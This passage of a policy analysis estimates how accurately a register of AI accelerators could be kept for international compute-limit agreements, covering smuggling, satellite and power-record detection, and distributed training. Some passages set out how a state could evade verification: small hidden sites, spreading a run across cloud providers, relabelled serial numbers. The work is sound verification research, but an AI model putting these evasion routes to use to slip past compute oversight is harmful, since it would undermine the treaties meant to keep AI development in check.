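Public estimates of chip sales contain both kinds of error. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's accelerator sales by dividing its revenue by average prices, quarter by quarter. The quarterly estimates for the H100 and the similar H200 add up to 4.3 million chips, and each estimate has a 90 percent interval. If the quarterly errors were independent, the interval for the total would run from about 4.1 to 4.6 million. If the errors were all in the same direction, for example because the assumed prices were too low throughout, it would run from 3.6 to 5.1 million.

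Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said the company shipped 4 million of these chips by October 2025, not counting China. His figure is rounded, but it falls just outside the narrow interval and well inside the wide one, as expected if the errors were partly shared.

The estimate for the newer Blackwell chips was 2.54 million, about 15 percent below the 3 million Huang gave, while the H100 estimate was about 7 percent too high. The two estimates total 6.84 million against 7 million, a shortfall of only 2 percent. Epoch AI suspects that it may have assigned some revenue to the wrong generation, which would produce opposite errors like these. A Blackwell chip has about 2.5 times the capacity of an H100, so the errors offset each other less in H100-equivalents, where the shortfall is about 7 percent. A chip count can therefore be more accurate than the estimate of computing power based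 on it.

Huang gave a figure of 6 million Blackwell GPUs because he was counting dies, and each package holds two. Anyone who compared his figure with a register of packages would wrongly conclude that 3 million chips were missing. An agreement could prevent this systematic error by defining in one sentence what counts as a chip.

Other mistakes are harder to foresee. In April 2026 Epoch AI discovered that it had inflated its world total by around 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent, because it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from those of unnamed owners. A statistical interval would not have covered this mistake, because it includes only the uncertainties that somebody thought to model.

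Estimates for makers that disclose less are weaker. Amazon's own chips account for 3.5 million of the units in the table, about a sixth of the total, and have no interval. For Huawei, Epoch AI's *Why China Isn't About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute* cited a report of 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while the institute's later table has 400,000. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, treated 800,000 Huawei chips in 2025 as a very aggressive assumption, double the highest public estimates. The table now has 800,000 for 2025. The sources may not all count the same thing, but production at Chinese plants is evidently uncertain by about a factor of two.

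### Chips or H100-equivalents

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They assign 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to Chinese owners. The other 3.36 million belong partly to smaller companies that can be named and partly to owners nobody has identified. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

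These figures are labelled as chips but are almost certainly H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google owned around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, so the total is near 20 million. The five largest owners hold 71 percent of capacity, or about 14.3 million. Adding CoreWeave's 852,000 and the 550,000 of Elon Musk's xAI gives 15.7 million, which matches the number with a known owner.

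Nvidia's models for the Chinese market and Huawei's Ascend chips add up to about 3 million physical chips in Epoch AI's table, but only 1.09 million H100-equivalents. The H20, for example, counts as 0.15 of an H100. Leaving smuggled chips aside, China has between 5 and 6 percent of the world's capacity and about 14 percent of its chips. An inspector who expected to find 1.1 million accelerators there would be wrong by a factor of almost three, even if no one had cheated.

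By coincidence, the table also shows close to 20 million physical chips, with 20.7 million sold between 2022 and late 2025, though the last quarter is incomplete. This is slightly more than the estimate from power consumption, partly because more than 2 million of Google's older TPUs draw only 225 watts each. If deliveries in 2026 at least matched the 9 million recorded for 2025, the total would now be near 30 million, less any chips that owners have retired. Twenty million is still convenient for working out percentages, but absolute numbers based on it may be a third too low.

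Even careful estimators can mix up GPUs and H100-equivalents. Epoch AI puts CoreWeave's stock at the end of 2025 at about 520,000 GPUs, with a 90 percent interval of 507,000 to 534,000. But the three parts it lists are 249,000, 247,000 and 79,000 GPUs, which add up to 575,000. The last part covers chips bought for data-center capacity due to open early in 2026. By Epoch's assumptions, that capacity was about 69 megawatts, enough for about 31,000 GPUs at 2.2 kilowatts each, or 79,000 H100-equivalents. The 79,000 is therefore probably a count of H100-equivalents mislabeled as GPUs. CoreWeave is one of the best-documented owners in the world, yet this mistake would have been about four times the margin of error if it had gone into the total.

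### Smuggled accelerators

Smuggled chips never appear in a country's recorded imports, so the balance cannot include them until somebody finds them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the latest study, estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3 percent of the world's stock, and is the average of two estimates, one of chips leaving lawful channels and one of chips on sale in China.

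For the first estimate, the institute added up the cases alleged in indictments and press reports, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for nine-tenths of that capacity. The institute then lowered the total to account for allegations that may be false or overstated and raised it for undetected cases, which gave a median of 530,000.

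The scaling depends on the share of smuggling that is detected, which nobody has measured. Epoch AI assumes 25 percent, influenced by detection rates of 25 percent for tax evasion and 33 percent for corporate fraud. Its text gives a range of 10 to 80 percent, though a note on the same page gives 10 to 60. If 80 percent were detected, the 282,000 alleged H100-equivalents would imply a true total of about 350,000. If 10 percent were detected, the total would be about 2.8 million.

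The second estimate multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each sells, and comes to 700,000. It is not fully independent of the first, because several cases appear in both lists, though they are small. Averaging the two narrows the combined interval, which is justified only to the extent that their errors are independent. The institute did account for shared error within the second estimate. It split 2025 into three periods and added an error common to all three, because drawing only a separate random error for each would have made the year's total look too certain.

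Earlier estimates were lower but no more precise. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, announced Grunewald and Fist's estimate that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024 (*New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National*, 2025). As part of their evidence, the two searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips. The sellers' claims implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though Grunewald and Fist called these data patchy and probably unreliable (CNAS, 2025). An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk later extended their model to the end of 2025 and estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents.

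Epoch AI estimates that 466,000 physical chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, with an interval from 211,000 to 1.09 million. They would add 16 percent to the 3 million chips that China bought lawfully or made itself, though anything from 7 to 36 percent is plausible. If China declared only its lawful stock, its first declaration could be too low by hundreds of thousands of chips. A government that had tolerated the smuggling would face an awkward choice about whether to admit it.

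Smuggling also affects the figures for other countries. The ownership data leave smuggled chips out of China's total, and Epoch AI assumes that none came from the largest buyers' orders, so they must be among the 3.36 million H100-equivalents with other owners. The median estimate of 660,000 smuggled would be a fifth of that group. These chips probably overlap with the million that Koopmanschap and Barten regard as unaccounted for, so the two figures should not be added together.

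Outsiders were able to compare imports with inventory for one company, Megaspeed. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, while Nvidia had found about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference is about 50,000, or 37 percent of imports. This does not prove diversion, since some of the missing chips may have been in transit or at places Nvidia did not visit, but comparing just two records was enough to identify a gap to ask about.

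### Failed and retired accelerators

Hardware failures probably contribute little to the error. The estimate of 90,000 replacements a year among 20 million accelerators rests on a single research center that replaced about five chips a year. Five failures in one year are consistent with a true annual rate of about 0.15 to 1.1 percent, or 30,000 to 220,000 failures a year worldwide.

Ordinary retirement is a larger unknown. Epoch AI estimates that an Nvidia chip typically lasts between three and six years. If every chip lasted six years, owners would still have every chip sold since 2022. If every chip lasted three, the 3.2 million sold in 2022 and 2023 would be gone by the end of 2026. Those are 15 percent of the chips in the table but 9 percent of the capacity, because older chips are less powerful.

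This uncertainty is about to grow because sales rose so quickly. If chips lasted five years, owners would retire about 0.9 million in 2027, 2.3 million in 2028 and 8.5 million in 2029. If owners falsely reported 1 percent of the 2029 retirements as scrap, 85,000 working accelerators would disappear from the register in one year. A register set up now would have two or three years to establish a reliable way of recording scrapped chips before owners retire most of these chips.

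### What random checks can find

If a share p of the entries is false, inspectors would have to check about 3 ÷ p entries at random to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false entry. The chance that one random check finds nothing wrong is 1 − p, so the chance that n checks all find nothing wrong is (1 − p)ⁿ. The smallest n that brings this chance down to 0.05 or less is ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p), rounded up.

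| Share of entries that are false | Number in a stock of 20 million | Checks for a 95 percent chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,000,000 | 29 |
| 1% | 200,000 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 2,000 | 29,956 |

If inspectors check 299 entries and find none that are false, they can be fairly confident that less than 1 percent of all entries are false. Almost 200,000 chips could still be missing.

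The formula assumes that inspectors choose chips at random from the whole country. In practice they would visit a few sites and check many chips at each, which is much cheaper but less likely to find false entries. If all the false entries are at 1 percent of the sites, an inspector who checks 300 chips at ten randomly chosen sites has about a 10 percent chance of visiting one of those sites. Remote attestation avoids this problem, because a server can challenge 3,000 chips at 3,000 sites in a few minutes. Inspectors would then need to visit only the chips that were switched off or did not respond.

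If clerks make honest mistakes in 1 percent of the entries, inspectors making 299 checks will find about three bad entries on average, even in a country that is hiding nothing. They would need about 1,550 checks to tell an honest error rate of 1 percent from a rate of 2 percent, with a 5 percent risk of a wrong verdict either way. Estimating the rate to within a tenth of a percentage point, when the true rate is 1 percent, would take about 38,000 checks.

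Each check must also test the chip itself, not just its label. In his *Written Testimony* to a House committee, Gregory Allen relayed a report that smugglers expecting an inspection had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines.

### Chips that nobody declared

All of these formulas apply only to entries on the list. An undeclared accelerator has no entry, so inspectors cannot draw it, whether they make 300 checks or 300,000. If a government truthfully declares 3 million accelerators and keeps another 1 million elsewhere, every check will succeed. The sample will support the conclusion that nearly all the declared chips exist, but it will not reveal the other 1 million.

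The balance can reveal undeclared chips only if an outside record shows that they entered the country or left a factory there. Chips bought openly from TSMC's customers would have such a record. Smuggled chips would count as missing from another country's balance, such as Malaysia's, rather than as a surplus in China's. Chips that a domestic factory left out of its reported totals would not appear in any country's balance.

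Koopmanschap and Barten use the ownership data to set a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. If about a million H100-equivalents are unaccounted for, no hidden cluster can be larger than that. But this limit assumes that every chip with a named owner is where the owner says it is, and it would change with every revision of the data, of which the April 2026 correction alone was as large as the limit.

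Another approach is to look for data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten cite software by Joshua Clymer that recognized every data center above 10 megawatts (enough power for about 10,000 H100s) in its test sample and missed all four below that size. The sample was small, and nobody had tried to hide the data centers in it. Koopmanschap and Barten think that deliberately hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out.

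### Plausible accuracy of each kind of reporting

No country has counted its accelerators, so any estimate of a future register's error is partly guesswork. Epoch AI estimates that five companies hold 71 percent of the world's capacity, and these companies already keep inventories in software. If their lists were accurate to within 1 percent, they would add less than one percentage point to the error. Most of the remaining error would come from the other 29 percent. These are shares of capacity, and smaller owners may hold more than 29 percent of the physical chips.

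For the existing stock, suppose that serial-number reporting left the count of smaller owners' chips wrong by 15 to 30 percent, since many records of past sales would be incomplete. That would add 4 to 9 percentage points to the total error. With batch reporting, an error of 30 to 50 percent seems more likely, because investigators would have more trouble tracing old shipments that resellers had split. That would add 9 to 15 points.

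New accelerators would be easier to count, because each would enter the records at a packaging plant. If resellers and small buyers lost track of 1 to 3 percent of their chips under serial reporting, the total error would be below 1 percent. If they lost track of 5 to 10 percent under batch reporting, it would be between 1.5 and 3 percent. If they filed as badly as American holders of radioactive sources did in 2009, when a fifth of transfers had no receipt, the error could reach 5 or 6 percent under either system.

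Threshold reporting would miss all capacity in clusters below the threshold. With a threshold of 1,000 H100-equivalents, the two size distributions worked out for clusters imply that this would be 10 to 40 percent of the total. The lower end is more likely for new chips, because so many of them go to very large sites.

All of these estimates assume that inspectors can enter the factories. Without access to Chinese plants, the figure for China's own production would remain about as uncertain as it is now under any kind of reporting. The table also leaves out chips smuggled into a country before reporting began, which could add 7 to 36 percent to China's lawful stock. "Measured" means a comparison with published figures, "calculated" means a sum based on estimates or assumed distributions, and "judgment" means a guess of the kind explained above.

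| Reporting | Error for new production | Error for existing stock |
|---|---|---|
| None, outside estimates only | Nvidia: 2% too low overall, 15% too low for Blackwell (measured against rounded company figures) | 22% of capacity not traced to a named company (calculated) |
| Every chip by serial number | Below 1% (judgment) | 5–10% (judgment) |
| Batches | 1.5–3% (judgment) | 10–15% (judgment) |
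| Clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents | 10–40% of capacity unreported, probably nearer 10% (calculated, with judgment on where in the range) | 10–40% of capacity unreported (calculated) |

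## How many missing accelerators would matter

Even with serial numbers, a register would probably miss 5 to 10 percent of the accelerators already in use. That would be good enough for an agreement under which governments only tell each other roughly what they own. If the agreement banned large training runs, the parties would have to work out what somebody could train with the missing accelerators.

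### Hidden missiles and hidden accelerators

New START could tolerate small errors because a few hidden missiles would have added little to either side's force. Ten secret missiles with one warhead each would have raised a force of 1,550 deployed warheads by 0.6 percent, and the other side would still have had its own 1,550 to strike back with.

Accelerators are different because an owner can pool them for one task. Ten thousand networked H100s can do in little more than a day what ten H100s would need three years to do. A cheating government may also need only one successful training run, since it can keep a copy of the finished model even if inspectors later find the chips.

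Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not only on their share of the total. If the world's stock triples while the register's error stays at 1 percent, the number of missing chips triples too.

### Training time by cluster size

The MIRI draft treaty prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations, a limit slightly below what developers used for models near the state of the art in August 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train.

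To estimate how quickly a cluster could reach that limit, Scher and colleagues assume that its chips calculate with 8-bit numbers and achieve half their peak speed. An H100 then performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, and the training time is the size of the run divided by the cluster's combined speed. The last column below applies the same assumptions to a run of 5 × 10^26 operations, about the largest published estimate for any model as of September 2025.

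| Cluster, in H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 5 × 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.4 hours | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 58 days |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 1.6 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 16 years |
| 100 | 117 days | 160 years |
| 16 | 2 years | 1,000 years |

The bottom row shows the draft's threshold for declaring clusters. Scher and colleagues call their assumptions realistic but optimistic. With 16-bit numbers, which many developers use, an H100 runs at half the speed, so every time in the table doubles.

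### One percent of the stock

The top row is 1 percent of a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents. If a register missed that many chips and one government held them all, that government could match the largest training run known in September 2025 in about a month. Developers have probably trained larger models since then, but a run ten times as large would still take less than ten months.

The 29-day figure assumes that the 200,000 chips sit in one networked cluster and stay available throughout. Real clusters break down often. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, cite Meta's Llama 3 training run, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 200,000 would be interrupted about every 15 minutes. Keeping spare chips and saving progress often would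 limit the loss, but technicians would have to be on site all the time.

The number of chips unaccounted for in a register also overstates how many any one government could use, because most would be scattered among small owners with poor records and some would exist only as mistakes in the paperwork. But a single gap can be large. About 50,000 GPUs that Megaspeed had imported were not found at its sites, a case Epoch AI includes in its evidence of diversion by cloud companies. If each counted as one H100 and they were all in one cluster, they could perform 10^24 operations in under six hours and 5 × 10^26 in about four months.

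### What satellites and power records can find

A government that hid 200,000 chips in one place would also have to hide the building. Teague and colleagues estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 150 megawatts, including servers and network switches, so 200,000 would need around 300. Scher and Thiergart point out that some aircraft carriers have reactors that produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a state might be able to generate much of this power in secret, but it would still have to get rid of the heat.

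Cooling equipment is the main clue in satellite images, and Koopmanschap and Barten explain why this clue fails below about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. A 10-megawatt site fits into a building of about 2,000 square meters but needs rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, against 43 percent of larger ones, so a small building with a row of them stands out. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits into a 12-meter container and can use cooling units of a kind found on 43 percent of American commercial buildings.

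Electricity records show a similar pattern. A data center draws power steadily day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock, and the United States alone has 137 identified mining sites with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. A steady load of 10 megawatts is therefore only a reason to look more closely. Scher and colleagues suggest inspectors might visit every aluminum smelter to check that nobody has turned it into a data center. A hidden site drawing 100 kilowatts would be one of millions of ordinary customers.

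The 10-megawatt limit is uncertain because it rests on one public analysis, which Koopmanschap and Barten say does not establish the smallest site that anyone could find. Intelligence agencies may find smaller sites using classified satellites and informants, or miss larger ones that a government tries to hide. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends imagery as one independent check among several, because permits and company announcements are not reliable enough on their own.

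Teague and colleagues studied an extreme case, a data center hidden on the seabed. Heat sensors would probably miss it in operation, except in shallow, calm water. Its construction would be much harder to hide. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables such a site would need. Most are commercial ships that broadcast their position. Technicians also couldn't get inside the sealed capsules to make the constant repairs that large training runs require. Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheating state would more likely build underground or disguise the site as a factory.

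Construction would be a good time to look for sites on land too. Scher and colleagues think large secret government AI facilities probably do not exist yet, so a government that wanted one would have to build it while others were watching. They expect this to change as governments come to see AI as strategically important, which is a reason to start collecting images before negotiations begin.

### One large site or many small ones

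Most writers on the subject agree that a site with 100,000 accelerators would be hard to hide, but they disagree about whether a cheating government would need one. Methods developed since 2023 let distant groups of chips train separate copies of a model and combine the results only occasionally, so the groups need far less communication than chips in an ordinary cluster. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated such training and concluded that a well-funded developer could exceed the limits in existing and proposed rules while keeping every site below every proposed reporting threshold. This criticism comes from within MIRI, where Rahman works and which also published the draft treaty.

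Rahman extrapolates the simulation's main efficiency factors from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model to as many as 250 times that number. The largest published run of this kind used about 5 × 10^23 operations, half the draft treaty's limit and a thousandth of the frontier run in the table. Rahman considers the general finding robust but the precise values very uncertain above 10^26 operations. The simulation also assumes that the cheat has enough good training data, which may not be true for the largest runs.

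*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes this as the strongest skeptical position in the literature. It warns that if distributed training keeps scaling, governments could within a decade lose the ability to detect frontier training physically. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that a developer could divide a run among several cloud providers, each of which would see only an ordinary customer. Counting chips would not reveal this, because every chip would be on the register and in its declared place. The providers could detect the run only by sharing information about their customers.

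Spreading a run over more sites also wastes more computation, so a cheating developer needs more chips in total. Rahman therefore recommends a chip registry as one of the best countermeasures, along with whistleblower programs, inspections, and limits on both the memory and the speed of unregistered clusters. For this reason, Scher and colleagues include memory in their definition of a covered cluster.

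More sites can also mean more people who could talk. In an invented example, each hidden site of 10,000 chips has an independent 2 percent chance each month of being exposed by an employee, a supplier or an inspector. If the 200,000 missing chips were in 20 such sites and spreading them out wasted half their computing, the frontier run would take about two months. The chance of at least one site being exposed in that time would be 55 percent. With 200 sites of 1,000 chips, each with the same monthly risk, exposure would be almost certain. But if a site with a tenth of the chips had a tenth of the staff and a tenth of the risk, the chance would again be 55 percent.

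Nobody knows the real monthly risk that hidden chips would be discovered. Baker and colleagues treat whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence as separate layers of verification that could each help reveal them, but rate the effectiveness of all three as unclear. Whistleblowing, for example, depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Even if one site were exposed, Rahman notes that a regulator might be unable to show that it belonged to a larger training run. With a register, the undeclared chips would themselves be a violation, provided the site was above the reporting threshold.

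### The accuracy that three agreements would need

Reports and searches can make up for each other's weaknesses. Any group of accelerators missing from the reports must be either too small to matter or large enough for someone to detect. The number that would matter depends on the size of the forbidden training run and how long a cheating government would wait for it to finish.

A run can only usefully last so long, because one that starts later with better chips, better methods and more money can overtake a slow one. Rahman estimates the longest useful run by dividing one by the sum of the yearly growth rates of these three factors. The result is about four and a half months at current rates, and would be about two years if an agreement sharply slowed research and investment.

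| Agreement | Hidden H100-equivalents enough to break it | Tolerable error if searches find every large site and small sites cannot work together | Tolerable error if either assumption fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| No run above 5 × 10^26, research continues | 43,000 for 4.5 months | 5–10% | 0.2–0.4% |
| No run above 10^24, research slowed | 16 for 2 years | About 0.0001% | About 0.0001% |
| Exchange of information only | No forbidden amount | About 10% | About 10% |

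**A cap on very large runs.** A site with 43,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 60 megawatts, six times the level at which satellite detection becomes reliable. If searches would find such a site, and smaller sites could not combine their work, the register could miss a few percent of accelerators without much danger, because a hidden site of 10,000 would need more than a year and a half to complete such a run. But if a government could hide a site of 43,000, a size that Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out, the register would have to be accurate to 0.2 percent of 20 million accelerators. If small sites could work together but wasted half their computation, the government would need 86,000, or 0.4 percent.

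Inspectors could test this accuracy with about 1,500 random checks of the chips that governments have declared. Undeclared chips are the difficulty, and none of the reporting methods discussed earlier would bring the error for existing stock below about 5 percent. Even for new chips, a half-percent error on ten million would leave 50,000 unaccounted for in a year.

The margin also shrinks with time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. The 43,000 chips would become about 14,000 after one year and 5,000 after two, and a cluster of 5,000 is too small for satellites to find reliably. A government could then defeat the purpose of the agreement with a run well under the cap, so the parties would have to keep lowering the cap.

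No chip count could enforce a limit as low as 10^24 operations per run. Sixteen H100-equivalents are less than a millionth of the stock, and satellites cannot detect a cluster that small. If the count were off by 1 percent, a government could use the 200,000 missing chips to complete 17 forbidden runs a day. Scher and colleagues rely on other methods for small clusters, and they rate supply-chain records and whistleblowers as very useful to foreign verifiers even for clusters of 16. They would also ban much AI research to keep small runs from becoming steadily more powerful.

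The requirement is less strict if the parties care mainly about violations far above the cap. A run slightly larger than 10^24 would repeat what developers had already done by 2025. To reach 5 × 10^26 in two years, a hidden project would need about 8,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.04 percent of the stock. Detecting a loss that small would still take a register more than a hundred times more accurate than a register of existing chips is likely to be. Scher and colleagues might not accept the looser requirement, because they chose a low cap on the grounds that nobody knows what size of run becomes dangerous.

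An agreement to exchange information forbids nothing, so missing chips do not break it, and the declarations only have to be better than what governments already know. Outside estimates of Huawei's production are uncertain by a factor of about two, so a Chinese declaration within 10 percent of the truth would be a large improvement. More accuracy would add little, because the stock changes so quickly. World capacity tripled in 2025, growing by almost 10 percent a month, so even a perfect declaration would be almost 10 percent out of date a month later.

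A consistent error also does less harm here. If a country always left out a tenth of its chips, other countries could still see how fast its capacity was growing. Scher and colleagues begin their staged path to a treaty with exchanges of this kind. The United States and China would first make limited declarations of chips, and later confidentially tell each other every year what hardware their most consequential AI systems use and where their data centers are.

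### Tests that would settle the dispute

Under a cap on very large runs, the figures for how many missing accelerators would matter differ more than tenfold, depending on whether searches find concealed sites and whether small sites can work together. Governments could test both without waiting for an agreement.

To test the searches, one agency could choose real data centers of between 1 and 60 megawatts, disguise some of them, and mix them with factories, hospitals and cold-storage warehouses. Analysts would then try to identify the data centers from satellite images, power records and other intelligence, without knowing which sites were which. This would measure the detection rate for each size of data center, including disguised ones, which no public study has done. A government could keep its methods secret and still learn how accurate a register it needed. But the secrecy would make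 it hard to convince a rival of the results, so the two governments might have to run part of the test together on sites in a third country.

To measure how much computation distributed training wastes, researchers would have to train the same model twice, once in a single cluster and once across many separate sites, and compare how much computation each run needed to reach the same quality. Repeating this with 16, 64 and 256 sites would show whether the losses grow as Rahman's simulation predicts. A test at 10^25 operations would be about twenty times larger than the largest published distributed run. Publishing every detail would help anyone trying to evade an agreement, so the researchers could report only how much computation was lost at each number of sites. If the losses were small, a cap on very large runs would need a register accurate to a few tenths of a percent, even if satellites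 could find every large site.
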